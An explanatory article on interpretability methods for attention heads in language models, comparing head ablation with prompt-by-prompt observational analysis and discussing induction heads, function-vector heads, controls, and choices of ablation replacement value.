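# Ablation or prompt-by-prompt analysis: how to study attention heads in language models

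## What are ablation and multiprompt dynamic analysis?

Ablation and multiprompt dynamic analysis are two ways to find out what an attention head does in a language model. An attention head is a small unit of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, and it carries information from earlier words to the word the model is processing. In ablation, a researcher removes a head and measures how much worse the model gets at some task. Multiprompt dynamic analysis leaves the model unchanged. The researcher runs it on many texts and records where the head attended and what it contributed each time. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research in which people try to recover the algorithms a network has learned.

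### Inside an attention head

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at every position. For each position it keeps a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vector begins as an encoding of the token at that position, and every layer adds its result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and turns the logits into probabilities.

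Feed-forward layers, or MLPs, process each position separately. Attention layers move information between positions, and each consists of several heads running in parallel. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 12 attention layers with 12 heads each, 144 in total. Much of this research uses it because it is easy to run.

Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. Loosely, the query encodes what kind of earlier token would be useful at this position, the key encodes what a token offers for matching, and the value holds the content that the head will copy. The head compares the current query with the key of every token so far and converts the scores into weights:

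$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. This function, the softmax, makes every weight positive and forces the weights to sum to 1. It also exaggerates differences: scores of 4, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The weights are the head's attention pattern. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values and passes it through an output matrix $W_O$:

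$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\,x_j$$

The right-hand form separates the head's computation into two parts. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which Elhage and colleagues call the QK circuit, determine where the head attends. The product $W_O W_V$, the OV circuit, determines what the head copies from there and how it writes it. A researcher can study either circuit while holding the other fixed.

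Each head adds its $h_i$ to the residual stream independently of the other heads in its layer. Both methods depend on this, because it lets a researcher overwrite or read one head's contribution separately.

### Sinks and firing

A head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant. The head then usually puts most of its weight on a token that contributes little, typically the first in the text, which researchers call an attention sink. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), a sink stores surplus attention without contributing to the value computation. Full stops and newlines can also act as sinks, depending on the model. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) reports that on ordinary prose, Meta's Llama 2 7B has two sinks, the marker that opens the text and the first delimiter, while in Llama 3.1 8B only the opening marker is a sink.

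A head can attend heavily to a sink without being idle. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) distinguish do-nothing sinks, whose value vectors are close to zero, from broadcast sinks, whose value vectors have ordinary size and add much the same content at many positions. They also show that if a head puts 95% of its weight on a sink and still outputs exactly zero, the sink's value vector can be at most about 5% as long as the longest value vector in the input. Their trained models process images with bidirectional attention, so the results don't establish how common broadcast sinks are in language models. However, measuring the sink's value vector can help distinguish the two types in either kind of model.

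A head *fires* at a token when it attends to something other than a sink and writes a sizeable output. The researcher has to choose a cut-off for each condition and should report both. *Firing density* is the share of tokens in a body of text at which the head fires, so a head that fires at 3 of 1,000 tokens has a density of 0.3%. Density depends on the text as well as the head, since a head that handles indentation in code will fire often in a code archive and hardly ever in a novel.

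*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a related quantity, the average weight that a head gives to the opening marker. In three models of four to eight billion parameters, removing any single head with a high average barely changed results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. But a head with a high average can still fire strongly on a few tokens, and exam questions are only one kind of text.

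### Ablation

Ablating a component means replacing its output with an uninformative value and measuring the change in the model's behaviour. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) compares this to a knockout experiment, in which a biologist disables a gene to learn its function.

For an attention head, the researcher picks a set of prompts and a measure of performance $M$, then runs the intact model and notes the result. In a repeat run, a few lines of code overwrite $h_i$ as soon as the head produces it, with zeros, say, or with the head's average output. All later layers compute from the altered residual stream. The effect of the head is

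$$\Delta = M_{\text{intact}} - M_{\text{ablated}}$$

If higher $M$ means better performance, a positive $\Delta$ means the head was helping. A value near zero means the model did about as well without the head, and a negative value means it did better without it. Researchers usually average $\Delta$ over the prompts, which leaves one number per head. That makes the method easy to repeat at scale. Olsson and colleagues, for example, ran more than 50,000 head ablations on their smaller models at successive stages of training.

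### Multiprompt dynamic analysis

The procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose a head and a large, varied collection of prompts.
2. Run the unaltered model on each prompt and save the head's attention pattern and output at every token.
3. For each firing, write down the current token, the token attended to, the weight, the size of the output, and the next-token predictions that the output raises or lowers.
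4. Sort the records, for instance by weight or output size, or group the ones that look alike.
5. Compute averages only after that, within the groups, and test any description of the head on new prompts.

Multiprompt dynamic analysis doesn't change the model, so its evidence is observational. It shows what an attention head did, but not whether the model's answer depended on it.

"Multiprompt dynamic analysis" is not an established name, and published versions of the approach use other names. The closest is *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which describes a viewer for attention heads built at Anthropic. The user picks a head that scores unusually on some metric and reads the texts on which its attention was strongest. The viewer also takes the pairs of tokens that produced the largest outputs and projects the head's queries, keys and outputs onto their main axes of variation,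 where separate behaviours may appear as separate clusters. Luger and colleagues treat these clusters as a source of hypotheses, not as a test. In June 2026, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced a public version on the website Neuronpedia, covering more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*.

Other work shares parts of the procedure. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) applies the comparison across prompts to features, which are directions in a model's activations that represent recognisable properties of the text. Birardi's pipeline generates prompts that keep a concept and vary its context, then groups features by how they respond. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains an attention pattern by the features that interact to produce it, which gives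 a fuller record of each firing than the tokens alone.

"Dynamic" is used as in software engineering, where dynamic analysis means examining a program while it runs. Static analysis means studying the weights without running the model on any text. Elhage and colleagues did this for models with a single attention layer and no MLPs. They multiplied a head's matrices together to get a table of how attending to any token changes the prediction of any token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, so they looked for summary statistics. One test, based on eigenvalues, classed 10 of 12 heads in one model as copying the tokens they attend to.

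A static table covers every possible input, including those that no collection of prompts contains. But it doesn't show how often an input occurs, so it cannot give a firing density. It also becomes hard to build in deeper models, where a head's queries and keys depend on the outputs of earlier layers. Olsson and colleagues cited this difficulty when they moved to larger models and defined induction heads by their behaviour instead of their weights.

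### Two test tasks and three measures

*Induction* means continuing a repeated sequence, such as predicting B after "A B ... A". Olsson and colleagues test for it with random tokens repeated in the same order, so that knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. On such a sequence, an induction head attends from the second A back to B and raises the logit of B. It needs a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token to the next position. Without that head, nothing at B's position would show that A came before it.

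*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the *indirect object identification* (IOI) task. The model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues generated prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and traced most of GPT-2 small's performance to 26 heads.

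Researchers score these tasks in several ways. Accuracy is the share of prompts the model gets right. Log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the right token, measured in nats; a probability of 0.49 scores −0.71. The model's loss is the average log-probability with its sign reversed. Logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". It equals the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities.

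The measures can give quite different results for the same model. Over 100,000 IOI prompts, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The right name scored higher than the other name 99.3% of the time, but its mean probability was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. The prompts were not identical, but most of the gap probably comes from the scoring, since plain accuracy also requires "Mary" to score higher than words like "the" and "him".

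Each measure of the effect of removing a head has a limitation. If the logit difference on a prompt falls from 3.5 to 0.5, "Mary" still ranks above "John", so the count of correct rankings does not change. If the model stops predicting a name at all, both logits may fall by the same amount, leaving the logit difference unchanged. Log-probability would reflect that loss, but it also reflects changes unrelated to choosing between the names.

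### One sentence under both methods

A researcher could use the Mary and John sentence to study a head that Wang and colleagues call a name mover. Ablation would produce two logit differences for the prompt, perhaps 3.5 with the head and 3.0 without it (invented figures), and the researcher would average the gap of 0.5 with the gaps from other prompts. Multiprompt dynamic analysis would produce an entry: at "to", the head gave most of its attention to "Mary" and raised that name's logit. On average, the name movers in GPT-2 small give 0.59 of their attention to the right name. When Wang and colleagues passed a name through these heads' OV circuits, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

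The record for an induction head on this sentence is more puzzling. At the second "John", the head attends to "went", the token that followed the first "John", and so should favour "went" as the next word, but the next word is "gave". Wang and colleagues found that later heads use its output as a sign that "John" has already occurred, which steers the model away from "John" at the end of the sentence. The record alone could make the head look useless here. Ablation can expose the later heads' dependence on it through a fall in the logit difference, but that fall would not reveal that the head had attended to "went".

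### From attention maps to head removal

Removing heads became a standard test after a dispute over whether attention patterns explain a model's output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces the history. In 2019, Clark and colleagues published attention patterns that closely matched grammar, with heads linking verbs to their objects and pronouns to the people they referred to. Jain and Wallace argued the same year against treating such patterns as explanations, because very different attention weights could yield identical predictions. Serrano and Smith found that deleting highly attended tokens often changed little, while deleting tokens with low attention sometimes caused serious failures.

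According to Kadem and Zheng, Wiegreffe and Pinter resolved the matter by separating plausibility (whether an explanation makes sense to people) from faithfulness (whether it describes what the model uses). An attention map can be plausible without being faithful. Kadem and Zheng conclude that maps are good for suggesting hypotheses, but that causal claims need an intervention.

The objection also applies to multiprompt dynamic analysis, which relies on attention patterns too. Its records are somewhat better evidence than an attention map alone because they include the head's output, so a large weight on a token with a negligible value does not count as firing. A description drawn from many prompts can also be tested on further prompts. However, a description could pass these checks even if the model does not need the head.

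Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, tested whether models need all their attention heads. They turned heads off one at a time, by multiplying a head's output by 0, in an English-to-French translation model and in BERT, a Google text model that they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Of the 96 self-attention heads in the translation model's encoder, only 8 changed the translation score significantly when removed, and 4 of those removals improved it. When they removed many heads together, starting with the least important, they could delete about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's before performance noticeably suffered, but removing more made it fall sharply.

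Michel and colleagues concluded that most heads are "redundant given the rest of the model" at test time. The words "given the rest of the model" matter because a head can look dispensable when other heads can do its work. The metric matters too. BLEU, the translation score, measures overlap with human translations across a whole test set, so removing a head that decided the wording of a few sentences would hardly have changed it.

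## When does ablation give a clear test?

Michel and colleagues measured what each head contributed to translation as a whole, and for most heads it came out near zero. Ablation gives clearer answers about a single, well-defined behaviour. The result is easiest to interpret under five conditions:

1. The researcher states the behaviour in advance, preferably with a reason to suspect particular heads. Among hundreds of heads, a few will always show a large drop on something.
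2. The prompts trigger the behaviour. Removing a head that continues repeated sequences does nothing on text that never repeats.
3. The intervention removes the named head's output and nothing else.
4. The measure is graded and has room to move, so that a partial loss shows up.
5. The damage exceeds the damage from removing comparable heads, on prompts that the researcher did not use to choose the heads.

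Induction heads are a good first case because researchers can say exactly what such a head should do and generate prompts that require that behavior.

### Induction heads in small models

Olsson and colleagues investigated whether induction heads explain in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets more text. They identified induction heads using the repeated random tokens described earlier, and called the heads' attention pattern on those tokens *prefix matching*. Their score for in-context learning was the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over 10,000 texts. A more negative score means the model's predictions improved more with the extra context.

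Researchers have described two ways to remove a head. A *full* ablation is the ordinary kind, which here replaces the head's output with zeros. Later heads may then attend to different tokens, because their queries and keys depend partly on the missing output. In a *pattern-preserving* ablation, the researcher first runs the intact model and saves all the attention patterns, then runs it again with the head's output set to zero and every head forced to use its saved pattern. Later heads attend to the same tokens as before, so only the content they copy can change.

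Olsson and colleagues relied mainly on the pattern-preserving version. In a model with attention layers and no MLPs, freezing the patterns makes the rest of the computation linear, apart from a rescaling step before the logits. Removing a head then amounts to subtracting from the logits every term that passes through it, which is about as clean as an ablation can be. But this version misses any effect a head has on where later heads attend. In the simplest case, an induction head uses the information from an earlier head only to decide where to attend. A pattern-preserving ablation should therefore make the earlier head look almost useless, while a full ablation would break induction altogether.

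In small attention-only models, induction heads appeared to account for almost all in-context learning from the time they formed until the end of training. Removing most other heads appeared to *increase* in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues explain that a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of the language or from the context. If an ablation damages the general knowledge, the context can improve predictions more, and the gap in loss between early and late tokens widens. A score that subtracts one loss from another can therefore improve while the model gets worse.

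They drew a firm conclusion only for the small attention-only models. In a model with MLPs, removing a head can shift the input of an MLP layer and disrupt neurons that have little to do with the head's role. Two heads that do similar work can also mask each other's importance, as a later section discusses. In their six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head changed the score in the opposite direction from removing the others, and they could not explain why.

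Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a stricter test on two-layer attention-only models in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. Redwood's researchers replaced a head's attention pattern with the pattern it would have if the usual description were exactly right, then compared the change in loss with the change from removing the head. For the head that attends to the previous token, the idealised pattern recovered 99% of the difference. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to the first token and to exact matches) recovered about 65%, and allowing matches on two preceding tokens added another 10 points. The description missed about a quarter of what the induction head's attention contributed. An ordinary ablation would have shown that the head mattered, but not that the description was incomplete.

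### Removing induction heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ablated heads in two much larger models, Llama-3-8B (1,024 heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304 heads). They studied few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains several solved examples of a task and then a new case. They scored every head for prefix matching on random tokens and removed the top 1% or 3%, replacing each head's output with its average over unrelated text. As a control, they removed equal numbers of random heads from the same layers, so that a difference could not come from the layers alone.

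One task was to label a four-letter sequence "Foo" if it alternated two letters, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if it was random. Another was to label a pair of words "Foo" if they were a fruit and an animal, and "Bar" if they were a piece of furniture and a profession. Because the labels mean nothing by themselves, the model has to learn their use from the examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent; guessing would score about 50.

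| Model, task and number of examples | Intact model | Without top 1% induction heads | Without 1% random heads | Without top 3% induction heads | Without 3% random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters, 10 | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, 5 | 83.1 | 72.1 | 82.1 | 51.6 | 78.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, 10 | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, letters, 10 | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |

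In Llama-3-8B, removing about ten induction heads, out of 1,024 attention heads in total, lowered the score on the letter task by 31.6 points, compared with 5.4 points for random heads. The effect in InternLM2-20B was smaller but in the same direction.

The two rows for word pairs show how much an effect's size can depend on the starting point. Removing the top 1% of induction heads lowered accuracy by 11.0 points when the prompt had five examples and by 3.2 when it had ten. Perhaps extra examples make the model less dependent on these heads. But at 99.4% accuracy, the model could also have become much less confident without getting many more answers wrong.

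Crosbie and Shutova then measured the benefit of examples on ordinary language tasks, defined as accuracy with ten examples minus accuracy with none. In Llama-3-8B, removing the top 1% of induction heads cut this benefit by 63.8% on a task of telling subjective from objective sentences, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%. On a sentiment task, removing the induction heads cut the benefit by 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without them. Hate-speech detection showed no such gap between removing induction heads and removing random ones.

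This score is also a difference, and it can mislead in the same way as the one Olsson and colleagues used. On a pronoun task in InternLM2-20B, removing 3% of heads at random seemed to reduce the benefit of examples more than removing induction heads did, partly because the random removal had raised accuracy on prompts without examples.

Crosbie and Shutova also ran a test that left the heads in place and only stopped each token from attending to tokens that had directly followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. In Llama-3-8B, blocking this pattern in the top 1% of heads reduced letter-task accuracy to 65.3%, close to the 59.7% without the heads. Most of the drop on that task therefore came from losing this one kind of attention.

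In InternLM2-20B, blocking the pattern in the top 3% of heads reduced accuracy to 61.2%, while removing those heads reduced it only to 72.5%. Crosbie and Shutova infer that the heads depend on the pattern to work. A simpler effect probably contributes too. Attention weights must sum to 1, so a blocked head moves its attention to other tokens and may write misleading content, whereas a removed head contributes only its average output.

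### Induction heads or function-vector heads?

Random heads from the same layers are a weak control if the chosen heads share a second property that random heads lack. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, argue that earlier ablations of induction heads had this problem because the chosen heads also produced *function vectors*, outputs that encode which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate.

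To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt averaged a head's output over many few-shot prompts for one task. They then shuffled the example answers, so the prompts no longer demonstrated the task, and inserted the averaged output. The more this raised the model's score for the right answer, the higher the head's function-vector score. They measured induction by a head's attention on repeated random tokens, much as Crosbie and Shutova did.

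In 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, induction heads and function-vector heads were mostly different heads. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both the induction and function-vector scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But in most of the models, function-vector heads had induction scores around the 90th to 95th percentile, and induction heads ranked about as high on function-vector scores. Removing a batch of induction heads therefore also removes heads with some function-vector behaviour.

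The overlap may come from how the heads develop during training. In seven models with saved training checkpoints, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores first.

Yin and Steinhardt separated the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads. When they removed induction heads, they kept any that ranked in the top 2% for function vectors, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still hurt it badly. In the smallest model, removing either kind had a similar effect.

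The order changed when the measure was the loss difference between the 50th and 500th tokens instead of few-shot accuracy. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Few-shot accuracy depends on inferring a task from ten solved examples. The loss difference reflects how much 450 more tokens of ordinary text improve prediction, and ordinary text repeats many names and phrases that an induction head can copy. The two measures test different abilities, so whether induction heads "drive in-context learning" depends on which one is used.

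The comparison gives function-vector heads some advantage, though, because their score is already a causal effect on few-shot prompts, the kind of effect that the ablation measures. An induction score only describes attention on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt scored heads on 26 tasks and tested the ablations on 19 others, which guards against picking heads that suit particular tasks but does not remove this advantage.

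The blocking experiment by Crosbie and Shutova doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either, because it kept the colon before the missing answer from attending to the labels after earlier colons, and a function-vector head could well rely on the same attention. The tasks also differed. One study used letter patterns and meaningless labels, while the other used mostly natural-language tasks. The case for function-vector heads is stronger for few-shot accuracy in models above a billion parameters, but an ablation with exclusion on the letter tasks would be a useful check.

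### Removing the head and nothing else

All these comparisons assume that the code removes the intended head. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found an existing implementation that did not, and measured the consequences in GPT-2 small.

The error comes from the way that software computes an attention layer. Each of the 12 heads in a layer produces 64 numbers, $z^h$. The software joins them into one list of 768 and multiplies the list by a single output matrix:

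$$\text{output} = W_O \begin{bmatrix} z^1 \\ \vdots \\ z^{12} \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^h z^h$$

Here $W_O^h$ is the block of 64 columns that belongs to head $h$. To remove the third head, a researcher sets $z^3$ to zero *before* the multiplication. The faulty code used a hook (a function that runs whenever a chosen part of the model produces a result) to set numbers 129 to 192 of the finished output to zero. But each of those numbers mixes contributions from all 12 heads, and most of the third head's contribution is in the other 704 numbers, which the code did not change.

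Huang compared the two methods on a copying task. Each prompt lists four common English words, adds a full stop and repeats the first three, so the correct next word is the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured by the faulty and correct methods had a correlation of 0.057, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001 and the top fives again did not overlap.

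The mistake is easy to overlook because the faulty method also runs without errors and produces a ranking of heads. Huang uses automatic tests to confirm that the hook zeroes only the chosen head's 64 numbers, and that the model's output returns exactly to the original once the hook is removed. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025), an ablation study of models with up to a billion parameters, also describes zeroing the heads' outputs in the correct place, before the output matrix. It leaves the attention weights unchanged and uses equal numbers of random heads in each layer as the comparison.

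### A measure with room to move

GPT-2 small got 99.5% of Huang's copying prompts right, but 0.0% on a second task, adding two numbers from 1 to 20. No ablation can lower an accuracy of zero, so every head would look irrelevant to the addition task if we measured only accuracy. On the copying task, accuracy could fall if an ablation did severe damage, but it would stay the same if the model became less confident and still ranked the right word first.

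Log-probability avoids both problems. On the copying task its mean was −0.83, a typical probability of about 44% for the right word. The model was almost always right even though it typically gave the right word less than half of the probability, so an ablation could lower that probability a lot without changing accuracy. On the sums the mean was −7.44, a typical probability of about 0.06%, and it could still go up or down.

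### Controls on new prompts

Huang divided the 200 copying prompts into two halves before measuring any head. On the first half, she removed each of the 144 heads in turn and picked the five whose removal lowered log-probability most. She used the second half only to test them. Reporting their effects on the same prompts used to pick them would exaggerate those effects, since some heads reach the top five partly by luck.

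Luck played a small part. The rankings from the two halves had a correlation of 0.974. On the new prompts, removing one of the five chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. Huang compared this with 1,000 random sets of five heads, whose mean effect was 0.029 nats, and with another 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen five, whose mean effect was 0.051 nats. None of the 2,000 sets had as large an effect as the chosen heads, giving $p = 0.001$ for each comparison, the lowest value that 1,000 draws allow.

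Three of the five heads Huang found in GPT-2 small cannot be induction heads, because they are in layer 0, the first layer, and an induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer. The other two are in layers 1 and 11. The head in layer 1 could be an induction head, but this is unlikely. Tom Lieberum, in another comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, found likely induction heads in GPT-2 models mostly from the middle layers onwards.

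The early heads could still matter to induction by supplying information to later heads. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 that an early head finds previous copies of the current token and passes their positions to a later head, which shifts each position forward by one. Alternatively, the early heads could do basic processing that nearly every prediction depends on.

Huang used the sums to test whether the five heads matter specifically to copying or more generally. If they matter specifically to copying, removing them should damage the copying task more than the sums. The difference in damage was 0.139 nats. By subtraction, removing a chosen head also lowered log-probability on the sums by about 0.27 nats, roughly two-thirds of its effect on copying. For random sets of heads, the mean difference was 0.011 nats, with a wide spread, and the comparison gave $p = 0.078$, above the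 usual threshold of 0.05. Huang had committed in advance to a single larger run with 500 prompts per task. In that run, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and $p$ rose to 0.274, but removing the chosen heads still damaged copying more than removing either set of control heads.

So the chosen heads reproducibly matter far more to copying than other heads do, but in GPT-2 small there is no good evidence that they matter more to copying than to other tasks. Huang does not claim that they compute induction.

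Even passing the specificity test would not have established that, as the DistilGPT2 result shows. That model passed, with a difference of 0.492 nats between the tasks ($p = 0.001$), yet three of its five chosen heads were again in layer 0. The sums are also a rather weak comparison because neither model can do them, so removing a head can only change how the model guesses numbers. A second task that the model performs well and that needs no copying would separate the two explanations better.

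Huang also notes that she tried only one division of the prompts and one family of models, and that all the ablations substituted zeros, which may itself do harm (see the next section).

### The cost of a full sweep

Checks like these take little time on a small model. Huang's whole pipeline for GPT-2 small, including removing each of the 144 heads, took 199 seconds on an Apple M5 processor without a graphics card. The run with 500 prompts per task took 429 seconds. The 2,000 control sets needed no further runs of the model, because Huang assembled them from effects she had already measured for individual heads.

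According to Olsson and colleagues, the computation needed to ablate every head in a model with $N$ parameters grows roughly as $N^{1.33}$, because each run takes computation proportional to $N$ and the number of heads grows as $N^{0.33}$. A model ten times larger needs about 21 times the computation. Olsson and colleagues also used 10,000 texts for each ablation and repeated the sweep at every training checkpoint, and they left out their full-size models because of the computation required. Larger models become practical to test if researchers first choose candidate heads with a measurement that takes less computation and then ablate only those, as Crosbie and Shutova did.

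### A positive result on abstract rules

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used that approach with Llama3-70B in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Each prompt contains two short sequences that follow the same rule and a third that the model has to complete. Under the rule ABA, for example, the prompt might contain "cat dog cat", "sun pen sun" and "tree cup", and the answer is "tree". Under ABB, the answer would be "cup". The words are random, so the model can only get the answer from the rule. It got 95% of 2,000 such prompts right.

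Yang and colleagues began with a hypothesis about three kinds of head. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* mark each word with its role, A or B. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* predict which role comes next. In later layers, *retrieval heads* find the word that currently has that role.

They identified candidate heads by activation patching, which copies a head's output from one run of the model into another. For the first two kinds, they used pairs of prompts such as "cat dog cat" and "dog cat cat". Both end in "cat", but the word plays role A in the first and role B in the second. If copying a head's output between the prompts shifts the model towards the answer under the other rule, the head carries information about the role. For retrieval heads, they kept the rule the same and swapped the words in the unfinished sequence.

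Yang and colleagues ran the ablation on 20 new prompts. They removed the highest-scoring head of one kind, then the top two, the top three and so on, until they had removed every head in the model. In the control, instead of each of these heads, they removed the lowest-scoring head in the same layer. For all three kinds, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero when they removed the high-scoring heads. In the control, it reached zero only after they had removed almost all the heads.

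This result is much easier to interpret than Huang's. Yang and colleagues stated a hypothesis about each kind of head and used a graded measure on fresh prompts. They also chose the heads for the information they carried, not for how much damage removing them did. A head that does basic processing for every prediction would tend to produce much the same output for "cat dog cat" and "dog cat cat", so it would score low in the patching test. Selecting heads by damage, as Huang did, puts such heads at the top of the list.

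The result also bears on the dispute over few-shot learning. Scores for symbolic induction heads correlated weakly with the usual prefix-matching score (0.13) but strongly with the function-vector score (0.82), so the middle stage for this task consists largely of heads that Yin and Steinhardt would class as function-vector heads.

Yang and colleagues used the lowest-scoring heads in each layer as controls, which made the contrast as large as possible. A random draw from the same layers would have been a stricter control because it would have included some middling heads. They also used only twenty prompts and did not check whether removing the same heads ruined unrelated tasks. Because they removed heads cumulatively, they tested the heads as a group and did not show that each one is necessary.

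A positive result applies to the model researchers tested. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained models from scratch on a similar task, with the same settings as GPT-2 small. Patching again picked out symbol abstraction heads, three of them in the first layer. But Li and Webb found that, instead of using the two later kinds of head, the model stores the two candidate words in separate parts of the residual stream at the last position. Over successive layers it rotates them, depending on the rule, until the right word is where the output stage reads it. Ablation could not confirm all three stages in these models because they have no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads to remove, even though they solve the task.

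## What should replace the output of the removed head?

A transformer has no "off" setting for an attention head, so a researcher who removes one has to choose what to replace its output with, and that choice can affect whether the head appears to matter at all. Huang used zeros, while Crosbie and Shutova used each head's average output over unrelated text. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a model.

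### Four replacement values

The head's output on prompt $x$ is $h(x)$. The intact model predicts $f(x)$, and it predicts $f(x, a)$ when the researcher overwrites $h(x)$ with $a$. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a reference set of prompts $D$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated prediction is from the intact one.

| Method | Ablated model | Question it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $f(x, 0)$ | How well does the model do when the head writes nothing? |
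| Mean | $f(x, \mu)$, where $\mu = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}[h(x')]$ | How much does the model need the differences in the head's output between prompts? |
| Resample | $f(x, h(x'))$, with $x'$ drawn at random from $D$ | What happens when the head supplies information about another prompt? |
| Optimal | $f(x, a^*)$, where $a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\mathcal{L}(f(x, a), f(x))$ | How well can the rest of the model do with the best single value in the head's place? |

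Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, explain the difference between zero and mean ablation by writing a head's output as $h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$, where $\mu$ is constant and $\delta(x)$ varies with the prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$.

Suppose the right answer is "Mary" on half the prompts and "John" on the other half, and the model chooses only between these names. The head outputs 3 for Mary and 1 for John, so its mean output $\mu$ is 2 and the deviation $\delta$ from that mean is +1 or −1. The rest of the model subtracts 2 from the head's output and uses the result as Mary's logit minus John's.

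| Version | Number passed on | Mary's logit minus John's | Average loss (nats) | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3 or 1 | +1 or −1, always favouring the right name | 0.313 | – |
| Zero | 0 | −2 | 1.127 | 0.814 |
| Mean | 2 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.380 |
| Resample | 3 or 1 at random | +1 or −1 at random | 0.813 | 0.500 |

When the head's output is set to zero, the model favours John on every prompt, because later layers still subtract 2. When the output is replaced with its mean, the model gives each name a probability of 50%. The optimal constant here is also 2, since any other value raises the loss on one kind of prompt more than it lowers it on the other. All three common methods reduce the average logit difference in favour of the right name from 1 to 0, so the loss is the only measure that distinguishes them.

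### Which prompts supply the mean?

If the answer in the example is always Mary, the head writes 3 every time. The mean is then also 3, so mean ablation changes nothing, even though the head still determines the answer. Optimal ablation also misses this dependence, because 3 is the best constant, but zero ablation reveals it. A description of mean ablation is therefore incomplete unless the researcher also names the reference prompts.

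*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) uses prompts in which every sum is one too high, and the model has to continue the pattern. It replaces a removed head's output with the head's mean output over 100 ordinary additions. This is sensible because a mean over the off-by-one prompts would probably have contained the "add one" signal that the ablation was meant to remove. Other studies need more than one mean. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) replaces heads with their average last-token output over 29 tasks when it measures few-shot performance, and with their average output over natural text when it measures loss on ordinary documents.

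Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compute a separate mean for each token position. But IOI prompts differ in length, and if only the longest prompt reaches the last position, the mean there is that prompt's own output. They therefore pool the late positions. They also don't replace the head's output at the opening marker, because it is the same for every prompt and so carries no information about any of them.

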